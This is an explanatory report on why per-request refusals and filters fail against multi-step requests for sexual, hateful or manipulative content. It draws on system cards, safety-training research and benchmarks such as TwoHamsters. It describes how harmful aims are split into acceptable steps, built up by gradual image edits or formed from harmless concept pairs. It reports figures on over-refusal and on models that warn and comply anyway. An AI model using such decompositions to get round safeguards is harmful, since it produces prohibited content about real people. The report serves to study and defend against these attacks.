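# Why refusing single requests does not stop multi-step generation of sexual or manipulative content

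## Background: how image and text requests are processed and checked

Generative AI models produce text or pictures from written instructions. The companies that run them prohibit certain outputs, including sexual images of real people, hateful propaganda and scripts for deceiving someone. They enforce these rules partly by training models to decline and partly by placing filters around them. These safeguards stop most requests that openly ask for prohibited content, but they do much worse against a multi-step request, which is a sequence of requests that together produce something none of them produces alone. A safeguard that checks each instruction and picture separately will find no violation if each one is acceptable by itself.

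NSFW ("not safe for work") content means nudity, depictions of sexual acts and, in wider usage, graphic violence. Much of it is legal, and providers differ over how much they permit between adults. The large providers ban sexual images of children and of real people who did not consent.

Manipulative content is meant to influence what a person believes or does by bypassing their judgement, for instance through deception, false urgency or pressure on a known weakness. Honest persuasion can use many of the same words. The two usually differ in purpose and recipient, and often neither is clear from a single message.

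### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a ChatGPT user has already generated a picture of a lighthouse and now types "make it night". That message is a request, and the request plus the model's reply make up a turn. A session is the whole continuous conversation. The request means little on its own because "it" refers to a picture from an earlier turn. So the product's software first assembles the context, which is everything the model receives to produce its next output: the provider's standing instructions, the earlier turns, images, uploaded files and any stored memory about the user.

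The software has to do this every time. A language model keeps no record between calls, and answering one request leaves it exactly as it was before. The twentieth request in a session therefore travels with the nineteen turns that preceded it. Some providers store the history on their own servers and attach it automatically, which hides the resending from the user, but the model still works only from what the context contains. Developers also shorten or summarise long histories to save space, and whatever they drop is gone as far as the model is concerned. (Who else can alter the history is a security question of its own.)

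OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes the checks that come next. A system card is a developer's account of how it tested and safeguarded a product. Before the request reaches the image model, a language model compares it with OpenAI's policies, and a request that fails goes no further. A second system, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks all the text and images entering the image generator. It analyses them together because an ordinary photograph and an ordinary instruction can combine to produce a harmful edit. If they pass, the generator creates the picture, and the safety reasoning model checks the result before the user sees it. OpenAI also attaches provenance information, a record of where the image came from, as metadata and as an invisible watermark.

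A text request follows much the same route, but without the image generator. If the provider uses an output filter, that filter checks the written reply.

These stages do not all work from the same material. The chat model has the full context. The image generator has only what the chat model passes on, which for the lighthouse might be the old picture and one instruction. The input check covers the same material as the generator receives, and the output check examines the finished picture. OpenAI does not specify in the card whether the first policy check also covers earlier turns. It describes a later review of conversations, in which reasoning models and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse and can suspend accounts, but it describes this process for biological threats. For sexual or hateful pictures, it refers only generally to broader monitoring.

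Outside researchers who tested such checks found that most assess each item separately. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests seven existing detectors on picture stories and attributes their poor results to assessing each prompt or image independently. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, also warns that single-step filters often miss harm that emerges only over several turns. A per-request check is a filter or refusal decision that covers one request or one output without its history.

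### From single prompts to conversational editing

Per-request checks made sense when they were developed, because the text-to-image models of the time took one prompt and returned one picture. A user who wanted a change wrote a new prompt, and the model started again with no information about the last attempt, so there was no history to check.

That arrangement stopped working once image generation moved into chat models. OpenAI's earlier DALL·E 3 models were a separate series, but its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced a generator embedded in the chat model GPT-4o that could transform input images. Later systems carry over earlier instructions, generated pictures and sometimes user-supplied reference images. By August 2026, Leng and colleagues had identified five models, all from Google or OpenAI, as essentially the only deployed generators with real conversational editing.

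Lee and colleagues write the new tasks as small formulas, with T for a text and I for an image. Plain generation is T → I. An edit is I + T → I, and combining two pictures is I + I + T → I. A session of four rounds becomes a chain:

T₁ → I₁, then I₁ + T₂ → I₂, then I₂ + T₃ → I₃, then I₃ + T₄ → I₄.

At the last step, the inputs are the third picture (I₃) and the fourth instruction (T₄). The first three instructions are no longer available, except through their effects on the picture. A check that uses only I₃ and T₄ cannot determine how the picture was made or what the user was building towards. Real products usually keep more than this minimal chain, so the missing information often exists in the system, but it may never reach the filter.

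Developers have recently put much of their effort into consistency between pictures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can produce several images from a single prompt. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that it can produce up to eight with the same characters and objects throughout, for example as a children's book sequence. Before that, users had to prompt each picture separately and assemble the set themselves. OpenAI presented the current version on 4 November in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). It keeps characters and products consistent as the user edits. Google moved its editing app to a new model the same month, and Gangwar's *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (2026) reports that the new model is less likely to make unrequested changes.

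Keeping a figure consistent across pictures makes the tool better for ordinary users, but it also removes a practical obstacle to misuse, because a set of pictures reads as a story only if the same figure is recognisable from one to the next. When one prompt produces the whole set, the harmful relation between pictures can arise within a single turn, and an output filter that checks each picture separately would still miss it.

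Developers can use OpenAI's image models through a one-shot interface or a conversational one, according to *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a guide by the marketing firm Digital Applied. With the one-shot interface, the session may exist only in the developer's own software. OpenAI then receives separate requests and would have to link them through its logs to reconstruct the sequence.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by the system

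A product can decline to make a picture because of a refusal or a block. In a refusal, the model generates a reply declining the request, as it was trained to do. In a block, a separate classifier stops the process, regardless of what the model was about to produce. Lee and colleagues use this distinction to split the refusal rates of commercial models into model-level and system-level refusals.

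Users often cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the request. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, a post on a Google developer forum, TKR_Josh describes switching off every adjustable safety filter and still getting no image. The model agreed in text to make the image, and then a stock apology cut it off. The apology was worded as if the model were declining, but the order of events suggests a block. OpenAI's error codes can be more informative. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, the code lists the stage as "output" and the category as "sexual" for a picture of two women in leotards leading a television aerobics class. The complaint also says that such requests always succeed in ChatGPT. If so, two products with related image models apply different filters, and testing one reveals little about the other. These are single users'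 reports, so they show what a block looks like but not how often it happens.

The terminology does not help. OpenAI files its first policy check under "upstream refusals", although the check runs before the image model receives anything.

The distinction between refusals and blocks matters for multi-step requests. A model that works from the whole context could in principle refuse the fourth step because of the first three, if its training prepared it to. A block can respond only to what the developer sends to its classifier. Someone who downloads an open model also gets its trained refusals but none of the provider's filters.

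For its March 2025 release, OpenAI measured the effects of the system's blocks and the chat model's refusals on thousands of adversarial conversations from manual testing. With the blocks alone, 95.5% of outcomes were free of prohibited content. Adding the refusals raised that to 97.1%, which cut unsafe outcomes by about a third. But the share of permitted requests that the system did not refuse fell from 94.1% to 85.6%, so over-refusal (declining permitted requests) more than doubled. Newer models may improve this trade-off, but it remains.

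### How testers count failures

The following example illustrates three measures common in this field. Testers send a system 1,000 requests, 100 harmful and 900 harmless. A check flags 90 of the harmful requests and 18 of the harmless ones.

- **Recall** is the share of harmful cases that the check catches: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags: 18 out of 900, or 2%.
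- **The unsafe output rate** is the share of test cases in which the system produced prohibited content. Ten harmful requests got past the check. If the model refuses four of them and complies with six, the rate over the 100 harmful cases is 6%. Papers usually call this the attack success rate.

OpenAI says its users generate 4 billion images a week. At that volume, a false-positive rate of 2% would mean about 80 million images wrongly withheld each week. The people affected are often doing routine commercial work. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the safety filter had begun to block entire categories of clothing and was pushing small businesses back to expensive photo shoots.

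For its Images 2.0 stack, OpenAI counts a violating image as caught if either the prompt layer or the image layer caught it. If two layers have recalls r₁ and r₂ and their misses are unrelated, their combined recall is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂), so layers with recalls of 80% and 70% reach 94% together. This formula overstates recall for multi-step requests, because each prompt and each picture looks acceptable, so both layers tend to miss the same cases and the second adds very little.

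Lee and colleagues use three AI models to judge which outputs are unsafe. Each gives a verdict and a risk rating from 0 to 3, where 0 is a refusal, 1 a harmless output, 2 moderate risk, and 3 high risk. On a sample that people also rated, the models' average ratings correlated closely with the human ratings (0.962). The researchers note that a low score can mean either that the tested model is safe or that it is too weak to follow the instructions.

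Studies also use different denominators. Leng and colleagues ran 4,950 sessions but calculated their main rate over the 4,717 that produced a set of pictures, so sessions that ended without one do not improve a model's result.

### What the developers report

OpenAI's Images 2.5 card has the fullest set of figures from a developer. (OpenAI has since added a card for Images 2.6 to its *Deployment safety* pages.) OpenAI ran prompts designed to elicit prohibited pictures through the complete stack. For the Sunburst model, 77.0% of prompts ended in a harmless picture and the stack blocked 21.9%. For the other 1.09%, a prohibited picture would have reached the user. That figure was 1.41% for the companion model, Flare, and 1.64% for the older Images 2.0, but OpenAI found that neither Sunburst nor Flare differed from Images 2.0 by a statistically significant amount. It also cautions that the prompts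 were deliberately hard and do not reflect normal traffic.

The categories differ a great deal, as Sunburst's results show:

| Category of prompt | Harmless picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

For sexual prompts, safety depends almost entirely on the blocks. Of the prompts that did not end in a harmless picture, about one in 170 got through, compared with more than one in five for wrongdoing. For hate prompts, the generator mostly drew something that passed as safe. OpenAI counts outcomes per prompt and reports no figure for whole sessions, so a bland-looking panel from a hateful picture story would presumably be counted among the 87.7% that passed as safe.

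Google publishes shorter documents called model cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* card reports a range of safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get prohibited output. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) describes a sister model that accepts audio and video as well as text and images, so a check would need to cover more than the written conversation. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, for an older generator, describes a safeguard applied before training, when the company removed unsafe images and filtered captions in the training data. OpenAI filters its training data too. This can make a model worse at drawing explicit material, but the model can still draw ordinary scenes, which are all that some multi-step requests need.

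## What refusal training teaches and what it leaves out

Whether a model complies with a multi-step request depends partly on what it has learned to refuse. In refusal training, developers reward a model for declining requests they judge harmful. They have traditionally judged those requests one at a time.

### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training starts with a collection of prompts, some harmful and others harmless but similar in wording. The harmless ones are included because a model trained only on harmful prompts would soon decline anything with an alarming word in it. The developer writes a policy for each kind of harm, and people or other models use it to label the prompts. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's former policy on wrongdoing as a two-way decision about the prompt. The model had to refuse if the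 prompt asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so.

Developers then fine-tune the model on example replies, with refusals for the harmful prompts and useful answers for the rest. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some developers instead use preference training, which needs a good and a bad reply to the same prompt. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models also learned to reason about the policy. OpenAI first showed a model the policy alongside each prompt and recorded its reasoning and answer, then trained on those records with the policy removed from the prompt.

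Refusal training teaches a boundary between prompts to answer and prompts to refuse, and its position depends heavily on phrasing. For example, Yuan and colleagues describe two prompts for exactly the same hazardous technical details. o3 answered one in full and refused the other, whose wording suggested bad intent more strongly.

The boundary is also shallow, according to earlier research that *ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on. Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of a reply, so in effect the model learns to open with a refusal. If the reply opens in some other way, the rest comes out much as it would have without safety training. This is a weakness in long sessions, because after several ordinary answers the next reply is also likely to open without a refusal.

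### What the objective rewards

In a simplified form, refusal training minimises an average loss over single labelled prompts:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a prompt, yᵢ is its label ("refuse" or "answer"), N is the number of prompts, and p is the probability that the model's response matches the label. Real methods score whole replies but average over prompts in the same way.

Suppose a sequence has four steps, a, b, c and d, each harmless alone and labelled "answer". If the model refuses each step 2% of the time, each adds −ln 0.98, or about 0.02, to the training loss. If it started to refuse d 90% of the time, d alone would add −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Training therefore pushes the model towards answering d, and nothing in the loss pushes it towards refusing, because the loss has no term for the sequence as a whole.

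More careful labelling would hardly change this, because the labels are correct for each step on its own. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested three guard models (classifiers trained to spot harmful text) on the separate steps of 253 harmful computer tasks. The models labelled about 97% of the steps harmless.

In a real session, the model receives d together with a, b, c and its own earlier replies, and the training loss does not measure how it responds to that combined input. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can have identical losses even if one gives an unsafe reply at every turn of a conversation and the other never does. The loss therefore guarantees nothing about conversations, though the proof does not show that real models behave that badly, since training on single prompts may still carry over.

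Li and colleagues also show how small risks build up. If the chance of an unsafe reply is at least p at each turn before the first failure, the chance of at least one failure in T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. For example, a 5% risk per turn gives at least a 40% risk over ten turns.

How much training on single prompts carries over to multi-turn conversations varies by model. Li and colleagues applied seven existing training methods to several open models, using 400 harmful single prompts with a good and a bad reply to each, and then ran seven kinds of multi-turn test. The training made almost no difference to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, whose average unsafe output rate started at 59.9% and ended between 58.9% and 61.7%. All seven methods made Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-27B worse, raising its rate from 47.1% to between 54.7% and 59.4%. The small Gemma-3-1B did benefit, with the best method cutting its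 rate from 62.3% to 53.1%.

*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) compared how models handled the same harmful aims in one request and over several turns, using 132 test scenarios. Over several turns, the harm score rose from 9.9% to 86.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.8% to 42.4% for Qwen3-4B, and from zero to 14.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. A low score on single requests was therefore a poor guide to how a model would behave in a longer conversation. The researchers kept only aims that divide naturally into at least three stages, so the increase would probably be smaller across harmful requests in general.

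### Aims that are unstated, distant or spread out

Refusal can fail in these conversations for different reasons. Sometimes the user never states the harmful aim, and the text contains too little to infer it. The model can then only assess whether its reply would be dangerous no matter who received it. Sometimes the user stated the aim tens of thousands of words ago, and the model has to connect it with the current request. The aim may also emerge only from several passages taken together, in which case the model has to combine them and apply its policy to the result.

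Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, measured the effects of distance and combination separately. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set covering subjects such as hacking, chemistry and social engineering. Each aim appeared in four versions. One stated it outright, and the other three required increasingly complex inference. Fu and colleagues placed each version in contexts of three lengths, from almost no surrounding text to 64,000 tokens, and always ended with the same neutral question. They tested 15 models, six with open weights and nine closed. These are the average shares of replies that counted as safe:

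| How the harmful aim appears | Almost no other text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Inferred, simplest case | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Inferred, intermediate case | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Inferred, hardest case | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Distance alone barely lowered refusal rates for most models, although Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55% at the longest setting. When models had to infer the harmful aim, rates dropped by at least 40 points even in a short context, and longer contexts lowered them by another 12 to 15. True refusal rates must be lower still, because partly helpful answers counted as safe. An automated judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for fulfilling the harmful aim, counted as unsafe.

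The models differed widely. At 64,000 tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 still gave safe replies in 75% to 82% of the inferred cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well in short contexts, but in the longest contexts it dropped to between 42% and 58%, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed below 20%. One Qwen model did better in long contexts than in short ones. All of these models are at least a generation behind the current ones, so the exact rates are out of date.

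GPT-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, could usually put the pieces together and infer the aim, but it still failed to refuse. Fu and colleagues tested this by giving it harmless aims in the same form, and it identified the aim in 95% to 100% of cases. In the hardest case at full length, it identified every harmless aim, but only 40% of its replies to the harmful ones were safe.

With 16,000 tokens of context, longer reasoning raised the same model's share of safe replies from 7% at its lowest reasoning setting to 76% at its highest, where it wrote about twelve times as much reasoning. Most of the gain came from recognising harm, as the share of replies in which the model combined the pieces but missed the harmful aim fell from 72.7% to 13.0%. Even at the highest setting, it gave a warning and complied anyway in another 10% of replies.

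Fu and colleagues put all the pieces into one request, so the model had the full context and no friendly exchange came first. Their result means that giving a model the complete history does not ensure that it judges the history as a whole. But in their tests the final reply was itself harmful, so a safeguard had a specific harmful output to detect.

### Judging the reply instead of the request

OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5. In safe completion, training judges whether the output is safe and rewards as much help as safety allows. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Yuan and colleagues define the reward as

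r = h × s

where h is a helpfulness score and s a safety score, both from 0 to 1. A detailed but clearly unsafe answer has s = 0 and earns nothing, however useful it is. A safe general answer with h = 0.6 earns 0.6, and a bare refusal earns very little. This addresses the case in which the user hides the aim, because a dangerous reply loses its reward whatever the prompt sounds like.

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, including erotic and hateful ones. It compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5. On its automated safety grader, GPT-5 scored 9 percentage points higher than o3 on prompts with an unclear purpose and 10 points higher on openly malicious ones. Human reviewers, who judged replies to 2,000 prompts about wrongdoing, saw a smaller difference, rating 90% of GPT-5's replies safe and 85% of o3's.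 For the two models that differed only in safety training, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe and 87% of the other's. They also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. Its mistakes tended to be less serious.

In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) apply the idea to images that a user supplies. They showed 18 models pictures of written instructions, some harmful and some harmless, and asked only for a description. A reply to a harmful picture counted as a safe completion only if it described the picture and warned about the content. GPT-5-Nano did best with 12.9%. The three GPT-5 models averaged 7.9% and the four Qwen models 3.9%. These scores make the models look more dangerous than they are, because describing a picture of a harmful question gives little practical help and OpenAI's reward does not require a warning.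 The benchmark mostly measures how often models comment on risky content in a picture without being asked. It also tests only one picture and one reply at a time.

Judging each reply separately does not help when every reply is acceptable alone. In the four-step example, s equals 1 at each step, so the reward reduces to r = h, and the model gets the highest reward by helping as fully as it can with all four steps. Safe completion is then no stricter than refusal training, and it may be more permissive, because it rewards the model for answering borderline steps that refusal training would have taught it to refuse.

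The available measurements are consistent with this. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), GPT-5 answered 1% of a set of harmful biosecurity questions directly but 48.3% of the harmless-looking questions derived from them. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 3% and 42.0%. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of safe completion, but GPT-5's training clearly did not close the gap between direct and derived questions.

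An output judge that also received the earlier turns and had a policy about combined results could give d a low safety score after a, b and c. But the model would need to train on conversations in which that happens.

### Training on whole conversations

Developers can train on conversations instead of single prompts by replacing each prompt xᵢ in the objective with a history hᵢ, which contains the latest request and the earlier requests and replies. They can then label step d "refuse" when it follows a, b and c, and "answer" elsewhere. The loss then contains a term for the sequence, at least for the sequences in the training set.

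Whole conversations also need attention, because a good first reply is little guarantee that later replies will be good. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tested 14 models in conversations where users clarified a harmless purpose over several turns. Conversations that began with a flat refusal ended up about as harmful as the others.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, trained models on conversations of up to ten turns about an image. They report that one 7-billion-parameter model with single-turn safety training scored 82.5% on single-turn safety tests but only 36.7% on multi-turn ones. The two kinds of test have different pass marks, however, and the same model without that training also fell, from 56.2% to 24.7%. It is fairer to compare training methods on the same multi-turn tests, as Hu and colleagues did with a 3-billion-parameter model:

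| Training | Multi-turn safety score |
|---|---|
| None added | 12.6% |
| Single turns, fine-tuning | 21.8% |
| Single turns, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 17.1% |
| Conversations, fine-tuning | 41.6% |
| Conversations, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 55.5% |

Reinforcement learning helped when the training data were conversations and did harm when they were single turns. On the larger model, the best score was 64.9%, but one rival method that used single-turn data reached 55.2%, higher than the 50.3% from plain fine-tuning on conversations. The training method evidently matters as well as the data.

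Hu and colleagues' method includes a reward for the whole conversation, R = λ · (lowest turn score) + (1 − λ) · (average turn score). If nine turns score 1 and one scores 0, the average is 0.9, which nearly hides the failure, but with λ = 0.5 the reward falls to 0.45. The scoring model receives the conversation history, so it could in principle give a low score to a turn that completes something harmful begun in earlier turns. If it misses that connection and scores every turn highly, the reward formula cannot correct the mistake, because the lowest score and the average are both high.

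Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several methods on the same set of conversations. The harmless conversations matched the harmful ones in form and length, so the model couldn't use either feature to tell them apart. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 75.9%. Their own method makes the model write an assessment of the user's intent and a decision to comply or refuse before it replies. Combined with reinforcement learning, this method raised the share to between 90.4% and 92.9%, depending on the reward. Without the written decision, the model did worse than the untrained one on conversations that human testers had written.

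Those human-written conversations remained the hardest even for the full method, with 58.5% to 71.1% safe replies. Ma and colleagues replayed fixed scripts, so they did not test how the model would respond to someone who adapts to its answers. Over-refusal also roughly doubled, from 10% to between 20% and 22% on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous. Changing the mix of training data may partly remedy this. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) prepared its models with a dataset that was 40% health and financial advice without any refusals, and the models became more helpful.

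Li and colleagues argue that conversations may not be necessary, because different histories often lead to similar harmful answers. Their method uses only single prompts but concentrates training on the tokens that matter most for refusing. On Llama-3.1-8B it cut the average unsafe output rate in the multi-turn tests from 59.9% to 27.1%. They also derive a condition for when such training carries over:

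risk ≤ B · [1 − ρ · (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] + leakage

B measures how likely the original model is to produce unsafe tokens in the trained model's conversations. The coverage ρ is the share of B from conversations that have a counterpart in training with the same harmful intent. Δ is how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens in those counterparts, and ε is how much moving from a single prompt to a conversation can change the probabilities. Leakage is any new risk outside the covered part. With ρ = 0.8, Δ = 3, ε = 0.5 and no leakage, the limit is 31% of B. If ε rises to 1.5, no reduction is guaranteed.

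The argument depends on training examples that cover the intent, and on conversations that do not change the model's behaviour too much. Across five models, the most effective of the seven attack types still succeeded 54% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 5.5%. The tables also list identical starting rates for Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Qwen-3.5-27B on all seven multi-turn tests, which looks like a copying error and makes the larger model's reported improvement uncertain.

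All these experiments trained models that reply in text, even where the user supplied an image. Ma and colleagues rewarded only the final turn, because the attacks they studied end in one harmful reply and because spreading the reward over all turns made the model less safe. This design creates a further difficulty for picture generation. If the prohibited result is a set of pictures, the user already has all the others by the time the model refuses at the last turn.

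## How acceptable steps add up to prohibited content

A multi-step request also has a formal definition, which Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, use in their tests of monitoring systems. A user with a harmful aim h sends requests q₁ to qₖ such that

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k.

The symbol ⊨ here means "is enough to achieve". Together the requests achieve h, and no single request does.

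A set of requests can meet the definition even if some of them are unnecessary. If a, b and c already achieve h, the set of a, b, c and d still meets it, but refusing d would not prevent h. A safeguard has to interrupt every group of requests that is sufficient to achieve h.

*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a mosaic as a conversation in which every turn, including the model's reply, passes one test, but the complete conversation fails another. This definition suits image generation better than one that covers only requests, because an ordinary instruction can produce a prohibited picture, and the turn then fails even though the request looked fine.

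### Why safety does not carry over to combinations

Suppose u₁ and u₂ are harmless pieces of information, and anyone who has both can reach a forbidden result f, but no one with only one of them can. Spera (2026) uses this example in *Safety is Non-Compositional* to prove that two safe sets can form an unsafe one. The proof depends on f requiring both pieces. If every result required only one piece, anything reachable from the combined set would be reachable from one of the original sets, and checking each set separately would be enough.

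Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and lists a provisional patent on the methods, but the two-part example is easy to check by hand. Spera concedes that the mathematics is old and that security engineers have studied dangerous combinations of permissions for decades. Of 900 recorded runs in which software used several tools, 42.6% included a step that needed more than one input at once. Such steps are common in ordinary work, so a monitor cannot treat them as a warning sign.

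Secrecy rules deal with the same problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists, US policy lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the separate items do not. The quoted wording comes from an executive order that has since been replaced. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues made an early application of the idea to language models in *LLM Censorship* (2023). They argued that users can assemble forbidden outputs from permitted ones, so checking each output cannot guarantee safety.

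### Three forms of combination

In **successive changes to one product**, the user keeps editing the same picture or text until a version breaks the rules, as in the four-step editing tests by Lee and colleagues. Suppose a picture starts at 2 on a scale of explicitness, the provider's limit is 10, and each edit adds 2. The first four edits bring it to 10, which is still allowed, and the fifth brings it to 12. A check on the size of each change passes all five edits, but a check on the picture's total score stops the fifth.

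The formal definition fits this form only if each qᵢ is the instruction without the picture it applies to. With the current picture attached, the last request is enough by itself to produce the prohibited content, so a filter can check that request alone.

In **several outputs with a joint meaning**, each output is acceptable on its own, and the harm lies in the relation between them. One example is the picture stories of Leng and colleagues, who explicitly distinguish them from repeated edits to one image. A text equivalent would be a set of ordinary answers that someone combines into a plan for deceiving a particular person. The service may never produce the finished plan, since the user can put it together elsewhere.

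With **harmless concepts combined in one request**, the user asks for two ordinary things in the same picture, and together they have a harmful meaning. All of this happens in one step, so a per-request check receives both concepts and, if it also covers outputs, the finished picture. If the check still misses the harm, the cause cannot be that it lacked earlier requests. Tests of this form therefore measure how well safeguards judge combinations when they have all the parts.

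### TwoHamsters: combinations within one request

In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built TwoHamsters, a benchmark of about 20,000 prompts based on 51 pairs of concepts, and used it to test 13 image models. Each concept in a pair is acceptable alone, but a picture of both would suggest something harmful. A language model proposed pairs while playing people of different ages, faiths and occupations, and experts kept the ones that met this standard. Fourteen pairs concern hate and discrimination, twelve violence and five sexual content. For comparison, 11,702 of the prompts ask for only one concept.

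A model can avoid a harmful combination simply by failing to draw one of the two things. Zhang and colleagues therefore use two measures:

- **The defence rate** is the share of all combination prompts that did not produce a harmful picture containing both concepts.
- **The conditional defence rate** is the same share, but only among prompts for which the model drew both concepts.

Suppose a model receives 100 combination prompts, draws both concepts in 50 cases, and 45 of those pictures are harmful. Its defence rate is a respectable 55%. Its conditional defence rate is only 5 out of 50, or 10%. In general,

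defence rate = 1 − A × (1 − C),

where A is the share of prompts for which the model drew both concepts and C is the conditional defence rate. These are the results for five of the models, ordered by how often they drew both:

| Model | Drew both concepts | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 58.5% | 14.7% |
| SDXL | 76.8% | 28.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-image-2 | 87.8% | 16.0% | 4.2% |
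| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

Models that followed instructions more closely produced more harmful combinations. The oldest model had the best defence rate, mostly because more than half the time it failed to draw both concepts. When it did draw both, it rarely avoided the harmful meaning. GPT-image-2 ran only 510 of the prompts. It did better when merging two harmless pictures or adding one concept to an existing picture, with conditional defence rates of 22.8% and 26.9% respectively.

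I would not lean on the exact figures.

The researchers used FLUX.1 to select the prompts, keeping those for which it drew the right concepts and reviewers agreed that the picture fitted its intended label. This selection method partly explains FLUX.1's near-total failure on the test. An automated judge scored the results, and its safety ratings correlated well with human ones on the benchmark (0.83) but much less on combinations from another dataset (0.49).

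The judge was also trained on data in which the two concepts of a pair appeared together only in harmful examples, so it may flag the pair itself rather than the meaning of the picture. One pair is a playing card and a chip, and many adults would consider a picture of them ordinary. If so, a model that follows instructions will almost automatically fail the test.

Zhang and colleagues also ran eight existing filters on harmful combinations made with FLUX.1. A standard NSFW image detector caught 0.6% of them, and the best image filter, Q16, caught 52.9%. A text filter caught 83.1% from the prompts alone, but its published accuracy and precision imply that it wrongly flagged about 35% of the harmless cases, compared with about 1% for Q16.

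Training on such combinations raised the recall of two filters from 21.5% and 24.7% to 90.6% and 84.9%, but they reached only 68.3% and 69.9% on pairs absent from the training data. The filters had evidently learned something general, but also a good deal that was specific to the pairs they had seen. Developers cannot list all the remaining pairs, since 1,000 concepts form 499,500 pairs and a news event or a meme can give any of them a new meaning.

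Removing concepts from the model also works poorly, because each concept has legitimate uses. In a test on ten concept pairs, the most protective of nine methods raised SDXL's defence rate from 22.8% to 44.6%, but it lowered the model's success at drawing unrelated pairs from 88.5% to 71.4%.

### What a check can decide without the history

With a multi-step request, a per-request check faces a harder problem, because it does not receive all the parts. Suppose the same step d occurs in 10,000 lawful conversations and 10 harmful ones, and that it completes the harm in those 10. A check blind to history receives identical input in all 10,010 cases, so it has to apply one rule to all of them:

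| Rule for step d | Harmful conversations stopped | Lawful conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10,000 |
| Always block | 10 of 10 | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| Block 1% at random | 0.1 of 10, on average | 100 of 10,000, on average |

Under every such rule, recall equals the false-positive rate. Blocking always causes 1,000 wrongful refusals for each harmful conversation it stops, so it makes sense only if preventing one harmful result matters more than avoiding 1,000 wrongful refusals. That may well be true for help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but blocking is much harder to justify for a change to the lighting in a photograph.

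A better classifier would not change these numbers, because nothing in the input distinguishes the two groups. La Malfa and colleagues prove this for any step that is useful in one conversation and completes a harm in another. A check that guarantees no harm must never allow an answer in the harmful conversation. It receives the same input in the harmless conversation, so it can never allow an answer there either, and its helpfulness there is zero. The same argument applies to a check that covers a fixed number of recent requests, because the decisive information may be older than those requests.

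Conversation history can separate harmful conversations from lawful ones if different steps led to d. Suppose a, b and c came first in all 10 harmful conversations, but in only 40 of the lawful ones. A check that blocks d only after a, b and c stops all 10 harmful conversations and wrongly blocks 40 lawful ones, a false-positive rate of 0.4%. One in five of the conversations it blocks is harmful, compared with about one in a thousand of all conversations containing d.

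A monitor can do this without keeping the full transcript. La Malfa and colleagues show that a running record can be enough if it always distinguishes conversations in which the next answer could lead to harm from those in which it could not. They also assume that refusing every request is safe and that conversations with the same record can share a helpful answer.

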